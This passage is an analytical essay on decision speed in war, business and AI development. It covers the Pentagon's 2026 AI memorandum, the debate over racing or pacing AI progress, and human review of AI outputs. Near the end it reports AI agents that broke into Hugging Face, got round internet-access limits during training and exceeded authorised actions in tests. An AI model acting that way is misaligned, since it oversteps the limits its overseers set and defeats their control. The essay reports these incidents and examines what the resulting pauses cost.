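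In this case speed and accuracy go together, because managers who hear about a sale within days have less to forecast. Stalk's remedy also didn't require less thinking, since most of the time he wanted to remove was waiting. By his figures, a product in a traditional factory was being worked on for between 0.05 and 2.5 per cent of its time there. One Toyota supplier needed 15 days to turn raw material into a component. Toyota cut that to 6 days with smaller batches, to 3 with a better layout, and to 1 by eliminating half-finished stock.

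A faster factory did little for customers when most of the delay was in sales and delivery. In the late 1970s Toyota could build a car in less than two days, but its separate sales company took 15 to 26 days to close the sale, pass on the order and deliver the car. Toyota merged the two companies in 1982 and linked its salespeople to the factory by computer. By 1987 the whole process took eight days.

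Workers in these factories also scheduled much of their own production instead of asking managers to approve each decision. This resembles mission orders. A person who could see the parts and knew the job still made the decisions.

### Boyd reaches the boardroom

Chet Richards applied Boyd's theory to companies in his book *Certain to Win* (2004). He saw in Toyota the same trust and shared purpose that had let German officers act without asking permission. His advice to managers went beyond acting faster, and he recognised that companies, unlike armies, have customers to please.

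Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, has since said that he uses the loop. In his April 2024 letter to shareholders, he recommended it mainly as a way to make oneself look carefully, and blamed incomplete assessment for some of the greatest mistakes in war, business and government.

Douglas Samuelson, a consultant, complained in *Agility wins* (2010), an INFORMS article for business analysts, that many others took away only the lesson about speed. He also noted that commentators often say a failed company couldn't adapt to its market, but would never have written about the company if it had been doing well. They are inferring who adapted faster from who won, as with the kill ratio in Korea.

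Scholars still apply military lessons to companies. Galetta, De Simone and Franco (2026), in *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments*, coded the themes of 388 documents and concluded that AI speeds up decisions but reduces managers to approving options a machine proposes. They found the documents by searching for AI together with terms such as "command and control", and did not measure any company's results. Their warning about approval may be right, but the study can't show whether faster companies do better.

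### Honda against Yamaha

Stalk's most famous example is the fight between the motorcycle makers Honda and Yamaha. In 1981 Yamaha announced a new factory that would make it the world's largest producer, a position Honda held. Honda had been concentrating on cars, but it responded with the war cry "Yamaha wo tsubusu!", or roughly "We will crush Yamaha!" Both companies began with 60 models. Over the next 18 months Honda introduced or replaced 113 models, while Yamaha made 37 changes. Yamaha's president then announced that his company wanted to end the war and was to blame for it.

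On average, Honda changed a model every five days and Yamaha every fifteen. If Yamaha's designers saw a new Honda engine in the showrooms, judged that riders liked it and set out to match it, Honda would often have changed its models again before they finished. This is about as close as business comes to getting inside an opponent's loop.

However, the figures measure tempo, and Stalk doesn't report how long either company's managers took to decide on a model. Yamaha's managers could have chosen a response the day they saw Honda's engine and still needed months to design parts and prepare the production line. Deciding was probably a small part of the cycle, as with an army moving its reserve.

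Honda also cut its prices, flooded dealers with stock and spent more on advertising. At the worst point Yamaha's dealers held more than a year's worth of unsold motorcycles, which they could not sell even below cost. Superbike Planet's *Scenes From Behind the Bamboo Screen* describes overstocked American dealers and leftover models selling for as little as half the original price. Honda's new models contributed to the glut by making older ones look dated. But a price war would also have hurt Yamaha, which had just committed itself to a huge factory. To separate the two effects, we would need a market in which Honda changed its models without cutting its prices.

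Stalk considered three explanations for how Honda produced so many models. It could have begun developing them 10 to 15 years earlier, spent heavily to develop them quickly, or found faster methods. He concluded that it had found faster methods, and Honda had cut the time it took to fabricate a motorcycle by 80 per cent. But he gave no figures for Honda's spending, and a company that also made cars could presumably have afforded a burst of it.

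Retellings tend to omit the other causes. A later BCG summary credited Honda's gain to its 113 new models against Yamaha's 37, although Stalk's count included replacements and he had himself listed the price cuts. He also recorded that the fight badly disrupted Honda's sales and service network, which needed further investment before it recovered.

### Whether fast deciders do better

Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, studied the speed of decisions at eight microcomputer companies with 50 to 500 employees. Her team interviewed 53 executives in 1984 and 1985 and reconstructed ten major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product or form an alliance. They timed each decision from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, until the executives committed to a course of action.

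Four of the companies Eisenhardt studied were fast, averaging 2.8 months per decision, and four were slow, averaging 14. The durations she lists for the ten decisions average 2.4 and 12 months, which is also a fivefold gap. The fast teams used more information and weighed more options than the slow ones, contrary to what earlier scholars had expected. They followed daily or weekly figures on orders, cash, stock and engineering progress, while one slow team spent about six months forecasting technical trends. The fast teams considered an average of 3.2 options per decision, and the slow ones never considered more than two.

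Considering several options at once saved time because a company could switch to another if one failed. A company that Eisenhardt calls Zap needed money and pursued an alliance, a bank loan, venture capital and a stock market listing at the same time. When its preferred partner walked away, the president quickly made a deal with the second choice, and the decision took three months in all. A slow company, Presidential, explored a single product option for nine months. When that option fell through, it spent five more months looking for a new one.

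Klein's fire commanders, by contrast, were fast because they rarely compared options. The two findings are compatible, because a commander repeatedly meets the same kinds of fire, while a company seldom chooses a new strategy and may need a fallback. Both groups had done much of the work beforehand. Zap's executives reviewed orders every day, so they already understood their position before Eisenhardt started timing the decision, and the measured time left out that part of their orientation.

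Eisenhardt concluded that fast decisions made in this way lead to better performance. Eight companies are too few to establish that, and she drew her propositions from the same cases she used to support them. Good performance could also lead to fast decisions, since a prosperous company has more options and less to argue about.

The industry she studied also favoured speed. Gavilan Computer, which had raised $31 million, filed for bankruptcy in 1984 after delays erased its early technical lead. One executive said, "We missed the window." But hurrying was also dangerous. *Strategic Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments*, in which Bourgeois and Eisenhardt drew their first hypotheses from four companies, described the consequence of error in this industry as "involuntary exit".

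William Judge and Alex Miller tested some of these ideas in 1991 on 32 organisations in biotechnology, textiles and hospitals. In all three industries, organisations that considered several options at once tended to decide faster. But faster decisions were associated with better performance only in biotechnology, the industry that was changing fastest. The model of waiting in the earlier section would predict this, because delay does the most harm when the situation changes quickly. With only 32 organisations in total, though, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit in the other two industries.

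In 2003, Robert Baum and Stefan Wally published the larger study, which used data from 318 chief executives and followed their companies from 1996 to 2000. Companies whose chiefs made faster decisions went on to grow more and earn higher profits. The speed came first, so the good results can't simply have caused it. But an able management team might produce both quick decisions and high profits, in which case telling a weak team to hurry would not help.

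All three studies rely on executives' accounts of their own decisions. Eisenhardt reduced the risk of inaccurate accounts by asking every member of each top team for dates and events and comparing their answers. The studies agree that speed and performance go together in fast-changing industries, but they cannot show that speed caused the performance, because the researchers could not randomly assign companies to decide faster.

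"The Speed Trap" (2002), a close study of one internet start-up by Leslie Perlow, Gerardo Okhuysen and Nelson Repenning, describes how the pursuit of speed can go wrong. The start-up's managers decided quickly because they believed their market required it, and their quick decisions created a need for still quicker ones. A company that raises money by promising to open in 50 cities by spring, for example, must hire 50 managers by then, and has no time to find out whether the first 10 cities are making money. One start-up can't show how common the trap is, but it shows that the pressure to hurry, which is treated in the other studies as a fact about the industry, can come partly from a company's own earlier decisions.

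### Being first to market

Deciding quickly doesn't guarantee entering a market first, and a company that deliberates for years can still be first. The rewards of being first, which people often cite in defence of fast decisions, are also less certain than they sound. In 1993 Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis traced the history of 50 product categories and found that 47 per cent of the pioneers had failed and that pioneers held an average market share of only 10 per cent. The companies that led these markets early in their growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

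Earlier studies had found much better results for pioneers, partly because they surveyed only surviving companies and so left out pioneers that had gone bankrupt.

Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in "The Half-Truth of First-Mover Advantage" (2005) that the advantage of being first depends on how fast the technology changes and how fast its market grows. When both are slow, a pioneer has time to build a brand and improve its product, so its lead is likely to last. When both are fast, a pioneer may profit for a while but is very unlikely to keep its lead, because the next version of the technology soon makes the first one obsolete. They illustrated this with cases but did not test it statistically. If they are right, a lead is least likely to last in the markets where people feel the most pressure to be first.

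### Why a market is not a duel

A pilot wins a duel when his opponent goes down, but a company that outpaces a rival still has to sell its products. Honda's 113 changes worked because they made motorcycles a matter of fashion and riders wanted the new ones. If riders had disliked the new models, Honda would have gained little from confusing Yamaha.

Surprise also does less lasting damage in business. A pilot who fails to notice an attack may be dead seconds later, while a company surprised by a new product usually loses some sales and then copies it. Yamaha still makes motorcycles more than forty years after its defeat. Copying also wears away the advantage of being quick. According to *Competing Against Time*, a new kind of strategy gives companies an edge for ten to fifteen years, until everyone understands it. Stalk's 1988 list of fast competitors included Sharp, which a Taiwanese company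 took over in 2016, and Toshiba, which left the Tokyo stock exchange in 2023. Speed may have helped them in the 1980s, but their decline decades later suggests that the benefit was temporary.

Several companies can also prosper in the same market. Yamaha's president ended the fight by calling for future competition based on "mutual recognition of our respective positions", an arrangement that fighter pilots can hardly negotiate during combat. Two companies that both treat a growing market as a duel may each end up poorer than if they had made different products for different customers.

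Business errors are often cheaper to reverse than errors in war, so a company can afford to make more of them for the sake of speed. Suppose a clothing company can either spend £5,000 researching whether a jacket will sell or make 200 and lose £2,000 if nobody wants them. Making the jackets is cheaper, even if none sell. Jeff Bezos made this point in his letter to Amazon's shareholders for 2015, comparing reversible decisions to two-way doors that a company should go through quickly.

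Mistakes are easier to correct when a company makes changes in small steps. Mitsubishi Electric improved its household heat pump every year from 1980 to 1984, changing the controls first, then the pipe connections, the compressor, the sensors and finally the motor's speed control. If customers had disliked a change, the company could have dropped it the next year. In 1985, Stalk reports, an American competitor was still debating whether to use integrated circuits, which it could not have brought to market before 1989. Mitsubishi got ahead by making a series of small decisions quickly while its competitor deliberated over one. Yamaha could not have tried out its factory, the world's largest motorcycle plant, in the same way and dropped it a year later.

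### Where speed does win

Customers sometimes pay extra for speed. When Stalk wrote, American makers of industrial doors took almost four months to supply one that was out of stock or made to order. Atlas Door took weeks. It could price and schedule 95 per cent of its orders while the customer was still on the telephone; other companies took more than a week to reply. Atlas charged more for the faster service and earned pretax profits of 20 per cent of sales, about five times the industry average. It became the industry leader in its tenth year.

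Atlas's rivals could see what it was doing, and surprise didn't paralyse them. They hardly responded because they took it for a small workshop that would slow down as it grew. They had misread the situation, a failure of orientation that faster decisions would not have corrected.

Other business contests are like duels, because the loser can't recover the prize by doing the job better a month later. When a share price changes, several trading firms may race to buy from a seller who has not yet updated his offer, and only the first gets the bargain. In most countries, when two companies invent the same thing independently, the patent goes to whichever applies first. A company that is running out of cash faces a similar deadline even without a rival, as Zap did.

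In each of these cases, customers cared about the delay, only the first company could win the prize, or waiting threatened the company's survival. Managers can check for these conditions before they hurry. If none of them holds, a rival's speed is a poor guide to how fast a company should decide.

### More code but few more releases

AI has recently made one step in producing software, writing code, much faster, which lets economists see how much of the gain reaches the customer. Programmers say they can now do in minutes what used to take a day, according to MIT Sloan. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They didn't compare developers within the same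 year because some who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately.

The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and independent agents complete whole tasks on their own. Demirer and colleagues measured output at successive stages. A commit is a saved batch of changes, a pull request is a request to add changes to the main project, usually after someone has reviewed them, and a release is a packaged version for people to use. The table shows the increase at each stage 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted each tool.

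| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Independent agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 31% |

Developers who adopted all three therefore wrote about 17 times as much code and made nearly three times as many commits, but published only about 30 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with people's own work, such as checking, testing and deciding what to publish. Suppose the output of one stage grows by a factor G while the people at the next stage do no more than before. With the values that fit the autocomplete results best, the next stage's output grows by the factor

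(0.75·G^(-3) + 0.25)^(-1/3)

If G is 2, the next stage produces 43 per cent more. If G is infinite, the first term of the formula vanishes and the next stage produces only 59 per cent more. Five such steps separate lines of code from releases. Autocomplete multiplied the amount of code by 3.3, and applying the formula five times predicts about 9.1 per cent more releases, close to the 10 per cent that Demirer and colleagues measured. Unlimited code would raise the prediction only to about 9.5 per cent.

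The formula is a simplification. Agents did better than it predicts because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. As AI takes over more of these stages, the gap between code and releases may narrow. The study measured how much developers produced, not how long each piece of work took, so it is only indirect evidence about the speed of decisions.

The evidence on releases is the least precise part of the study. Demirer and colleagues could count them only for the minority of developers who had published releases before adopting a tool. Among users of supervised agents, releases rose 29 per cent with Claude Code but barely changed with the tools from GitHub and OpenAI, and the margins of error were wide. Developers also chose when to adopt, and busy people may be more likely to try new tools. As a check, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who took up Docker,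 a non-AI tool, and found a lasting rise in commits of 23 per cent, far below the 109 per cent for supervised agents. The study covers only public code, so it leaves out software companies write for themselves.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the stores they studied. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79 to 86 per cent. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to discover them than before.

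## "Speed wins" in the AI race

Armed forces also lose much of the benefit of faster invention, because a new tool doesn't help soldiers until someone has tested it, approved it and trained them to use it. In January 2026 the US government decided that its forces were taking too long over these steps. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued a memorandum on 9 January in which Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" force. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins".

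### The memorandum of January 2026

Hegseth's "therefore" holds only if military AI really is a race. The fastest runner wins a race by definition, because all the runners head for the same finishing line and aren't allowed to interfere with one another. A military enemy can jam, deceive and bomb. Hegseth also names no finishing line, and in a race that lasts for the foreseeable future, being ahead at any given moment isn't the same as winning.

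He then told the department to treat "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". He did not define cycle time, which can hardly mean the same thing throughout the department. Its Chief Digital and AI Office has to report monthly on the "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" of seven flagship projects. One, Agent Network, is to build AI agents for battle management, including the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another, GenAI.mil, offers chatbots to three million staff. A shorter cycle might mean less time between detecting a gun and shelling it in Agent Network, but it probably means faster paperwork in GenAI.mil.

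The most quoted claim in Hegseth's memorandum is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to do what its makers intend. If Hegseth meant that, he was accepting military software that sometimes does things its makers did not intend. But officials also use the word for agreement between offices, and elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only to mean fitting a policy. Either reading is possible, and the second is less alarming, although the office that has not yet agreed may be the one that checks for safety.

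Whatever he meant, he compared the two risks once for everything the department does with AI, but the right answer differs from one system to another. Suppose a new jammer would save two soldiers a month from enemy drones, and three months of testing would show whether it has a dangerous fault. There is a one in ten chance that it does, in which case it would bring down a friendly aircraft and kill 20 people. The delay would lead to six deaths, and testing would prevent two on average, so the army should send the jammer now. Suppose instead that software for choosing missile targets would also save two soldiers a month and is just as likely to be faulty, but its fault would kill 100 people. The delay would still lead to six deaths, but testing would prevent ten on average, so the army should wait.

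Hegseth also promised a "wartime approach to blockers". He wants to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, security authorisations, testing, certification, contracting and hiring, "and other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The first part suggests that he wants testing to run more smoothly, but "other policies" suggests that he sees testing itself as an obstacle. A new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive any requirement not imposed by statute, will in effect decide which reading applies.

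The department must also arrange with its suppliers to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and this will be a primary criterion when it buys. Thorough testing is still possible if a supplier provides a model before its release. Testers who first see the model on release day have less than a month to find out how it fails, and users must relearn how the model behaves with every new version.

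The incentives also favour haste. The AI office will rank a wider group of projects by "speed and impact", and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for their missions. If a project leader stops for an extra test, his next monthly report will show the delay but not any accident the test prevented.

### Human approval and Directive 3000.09

Hegseth did not order anyone to remove human approval from decisions to use force. He mentioned neither the subject nor the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which sets rules for weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to approve each shot, so a captain who authorises his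 ship's gun in advance can comply with it.

Officials could still use the memorandum to weaken the directive. Because the directive is department policy rather than a statute, the board's power to waive requirements seems broad enough to cover it. Hegseth also told the AI office to bring all existing guidance on AI into line with the memorandum, and told buyers to put the words "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. A company that sells the department a model on condition that no weapon uses it to fire without a person's approval would have to drop that condition, because US law does not forbid such weapons. The memorandum's text permits these outcomes but does not show that Hegseth intended them.

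The directive is under revision. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update it and required a review every year afterwards. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth, worried that a rapid update might compress testing or curtail the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement over force (Gallego, 2026). The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version in mid-August. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no replacement appears to have come out by early December, so the old rules seem to remain in force.

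A new version of the rules may have to settle what they cover as well as how strict they are. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would extend the rules to targeting software that doesn't itself fire weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes people for using terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably, and warns that this could lead to dangerous oversights.

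In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published what officials had told it about 10 of the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects. Officials on six projects had identified risks in using their systems in operations, those on four said their requirements did not match the department's tenets for responsible AI, and those on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the source of these figures, adds that most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets and that some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to show whether the rest follow the tenets. The division that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February, a month after the memorandum,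 so at least some of the neglect of the tenets probably began before the memorandum.

The department has also kept human review where it thinks mistakes would be serious. Its software rules, which took effect on 8 September, require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to code that affects security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

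### From faster decisions to stronger models

Admiral Cooper was talking about combat when he praised AI for helping his officers decide before the enemy in Iran could react. Hegseth's memorandum uses language similar to Boyd's about releasing software, calling for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, went further. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," he said in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, and he promised that the department would match the speed of America's AI industry. He meant the speed of companies building models, whose closest rivals are often one another.

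The same word therefore covers contests with different rivals and different stakes.

| What goes faster | Who the rival is | What ends the contest | Does coming first disable the loser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding in a fight | The enemy force within reach | A hit, a retreat or a surrender | Often |
| Fielding new tools | Other countries' armed forces | Nothing, while both sides keep arming | Only if war comes before the loser catches up |
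| Building stronger models | Other AI companies, at home and abroad | Nothing so far | Not so far |

Hegseth's order of 28 September 2026 covers only the fielding of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need, one service may not repeat another's safety review without a good reason, and a system that looks low-risk in testing can get interim approval while the paperwork continues. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, which is a better rule than the one in January because the answer can differ from case to case. The order does not change the rules on operational use, which shows that an army can buy and approve weapons faster without taking anyone out of the decision to fire.

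Two days later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. A memorandum of 30 November set 1 October 2027 for the command to begin initial operations, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The officials in charge call their work Project Agincourt. Hegseth explained the name by saying that in 1415 an outnumbered English army had beaten the French with a new technology, the longbow.

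English archers had already defeated the French with the longbow at Crécy in 1346, so by Agincourt the French had had 69 years to find an answer. Agincourt is good evidence that failing to adapt to a weapon is dangerous, but poor evidence that fielding it a year or two before a rival is valuable. Vincent points out that France went on to win the war. More recent rivals have responded faster. In 2024, Russian units began using drones that radio jamming can't stop because they are guided by fibre-optic cable, and Ukrainian units soon had their own.

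Coming first matters even less directly in model-building. When one company releases a stronger model, its rivals' models still work as well as they did before. Hegseth's 30-day rule is based on the assumption that the best model will keep changing, and he also told programme managers to design systems whose components can be swapped "at commercial velocity". If the department can switch to whichever American company is ahead, soldiers have little reason to care which one that is and more reason to care whether an enemy has a better model.

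A stronger model can lengthen the decision cycle, because large models often take longer to answer. A drone that has to dodge a net in a tenth of a second needs a small model on board, which may be less capable than a larger model released a year earlier.

The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* interprets the January strategy as intentionally combining defence modernisation with economic competitiveness. The two may well support each other, but evidence about one is not evidence about the other. Someone who accepts that a gunner must fire within seconds may then accept a shorter test for a new AI model, although the gunner's time limit has nothing to do with how long the model should be tested.

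### The case for racing

The best argument for racing to build models is that a lead may last. If the best system is also the best at building its successor, the company or country that owns it might keep extending its lead. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants the industry to slow down, but he wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry".

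Whether the leader's advantage compounds depends on how quickly the followers improve. Suppose the ability of models doubles every four months. A company six months ahead then has models that are 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as able as its rival's, and the ratio stays at 2.8 while both keep up this pace. If the leader's models then help it double their ability every three months while the rival still needs four, the ratio reaches 5.7 after a year. But the rival can read published methods, hire the leader's staff and learn from the leader's products, which would shrink the gap. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger. If the leader's advantage does compound, the contest has something like a finishing line, and comparing it to a race makes much more sense.

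Deterrence is a second reason to hurry. A government that expects its attack to fail is less likely to launch it, and an army can't defeat an attack with weapons that are still waiting for approval. This is a good argument for fielding defences quickly but a weaker one for leading in AI generally, since a defender needs only enough capability to make the attack fail. A very large lead might even provoke an attack, because a rival that fears it will soon be helpless has a reason to strike while it can.

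Advocates of racing also argue that rivals will not wait, and the negotiations on autonomous weapons in Geneva support that claim. In November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted states to draft binding rules within a year. Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines. The countries eventually gave themselves two years to suggest rules, which may or may not be binding, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). A government could reasonably conclude that others will keep building these weapons. But the United States can't cite the outcome as proof that others are unwilling to stop, because its own delegation asked for more time and weaker rules.

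### The case for pacing

Whether a country or company should race because its rivals might depends on how much it would gain by racing alone. Suppose two rivals each choose between racing and pacing, which means slowing down enough to test properly. If both pace, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1, and one that paces while the other races gets nothing. If racing alone is worth 4, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual way out is an agreement with penalties for breaking it.

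If racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because badly tested systems often harm the side that builds them, each side prefers to pace as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Penalties then matter less, and the rivals mainly need a way to check on each other.

Employees argued for pacing in a letter in July 2026. On 12 September, Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. This is the most practical of the proposals, because a company loses little by going first and could give its rivals some of the assurance they would need before slowing down.

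The replies were mostly supportive, but few included commitments. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns the rival company xAI, posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model called Muse over safety and security concerns. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

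Zuckerberg's reply raises the most serious objection, that companies don't need a collective agreement if they hold back unsafe products on their own. It is plausible that they would when the fault is obvious and would embarrass them, but less so when the danger is uncertain, most of the harm would fall on other people, and a competitor is about to release something similar. Meta's delay shows that a company can wait, but not how long it would wait while losing customers.

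Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, so companies would probably need a government's permission to coordinate a slowdown. An agreement could also protect whoever is ahead when it starts. Anthropic is one of the leading companies, so Amodei's proposal could benefit it commercially, though this doesn't make his arguments wrong. A slowdown by American companies also wouldn't restrain foreign ones, so his third proposal matters most to anyone worried about China.

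### What OpenAI's pauses cost

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts a site where developers share models. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own account, "Path to Astra", of September 2026. On 3 September it began to release GPT-6 Astra. That month Astra scored 167, the highest score on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests.

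OpenAI therefore paused and still came first, which is evidence against the idea that any delay loses the race. It is weak evidence of how much a delay sets a company back, because OpenAI had already built much of Astra before the pause. The company was publicly discussing Astra's possible dangers on 7 August, according to Reuters. If the pause delayed anything, it was more likely the models that come after Astra, and September's index can't show that.

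The pause was also too short to show up in the index. Epoch has found that the top score rises by about 14 points a year, so two weeks of progress are worth about half a point, and a difference that small could easily come from the choice of tests. We also don't know whether Astra would have come out in August without the pause. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic also described pausing its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, so OpenAI may have lost less ground than it would have against a rival working at full speed.

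A longer interruption began in September, after an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access on the 20th. OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tools, and those models' use of tools. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

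Customers could see this delay, but it reflected both caution and the fault itself. OpenAI would have had to repair a model that exceeded its authority sooner or later, and doing so after release might have taken longer and allowed more damage. Measuring the effect of caution alone would require comparing several companies with similar models, some that paused for different lengths of time and some that did not. At a steady 14 points a year, a six-month pause would set a company back about seven points, which might be enough to lose the lead to a close rival that did not stop.

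## What human review catches and what it costs

OpenAI paused its work in 2026 because AI agents had done things that nobody had approved. Human review is meant to stop such actions before they take effect. Review takes time, and its value depends on what the reviewer can notice and what they can do about it.

### What a reviewer is for

In a hospital where software proposes prescriptions and a pharmacist approves them, the pharmacist may catch an error, such as a dose of 50 milligrams for a patient who needs 5. She may also know something the software doesn't, such as that the patient's daughter has just phoned to say he has stopped eating. When she signs, she takes responsibility, so the family has someone to question if he comes to harm. If she also records why she changed a prescription, the software's makers can correct the fault.

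| Job | Time needed | Information needed | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch errors | Seconds for a gross error, longer for a subtle one | The facts behind the proposal | To refuse or correct it |
| Supply context | Enough to ask someone else | Something the system does not have | To delay the action |
| Carry responsibility | Enough to make refusal a real option | The likely consequences and how often the system is wrong | To refuse without punishment |
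| Give feedback | None before the action | How the case turned out | To get the system changed |

Feedback doesn't have to slow anything down, since the pharmacist can write her notes the next day. Taking responsibility is the easiest of these jobs to fake. If she has to approve 600 prescriptions an hour, she has six seconds for each, and her signature mainly determines who gets blamed for a mistake.

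*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, in which people lose control if any step fails. If a pharmacist spots a wrong dose after the nurse has given it, she has sensed the problem and judged it correctly, but she can no longer intervene.

### Approvals in twenty seconds

The best-known claim about hasty review comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call on Lavender, a program the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants. He interviewed six intelligence officers, one of whom said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each person the program marked before authorising a bombing, just long enough to check that the person was a man. Abraham also wrote that the officers knew the program was wrong in about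 10 per cent of cases.

The Israeli military disputed this, describing Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and saying that analysts had to examine each target independently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also write that the reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. Relying on a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they write that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike.

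These accounts differ on where the fault lies, and both could be partly right. If commanders accept targets at 90 per cent confidence, and the program's confidence is accurate, about 10 of every 100 targets will be wrong unless a reviewer has evidence the program lacked. Checking that the target is a man will catch a woman the program marked by mistake, but not a man who has a militant's old phone.

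Twenty seconds can be long enough to decide. Many of the fire commanders whom Klein and his colleagues interviewed decided in under 30 seconds, but they had long experience and were looking at the fire itself. An officer who sees only a name and a score has little that experience could help them recognise.

### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues also ran an experiment on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

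Participants judged whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. They had 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds an AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended 9.0 per cent of the time, and the cadets did so 3.9 per cent of the time. These are percentages of all such rounds, including those in which the AI was right. For the rounds in which it was wrong, a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, trust in AI and other differences estimated the rates at 18.2 and 8.3 per cent. By both measures, the cadets followed bad advice about half as often as the public.

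The cadets also changed their answers more often when they had heard that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when they had heard that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). The public made almost no distinction between the two.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and exposure to AI may explain the difference, though they did not test this. Skill could also explain part of it. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has less reason to resist advice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when people had much more experience of AI.

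An accurate system may be harder to review than the one in the experiment, which was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer whose software has been right 500 times in a row has had much less practice doubting it than the cadets had.

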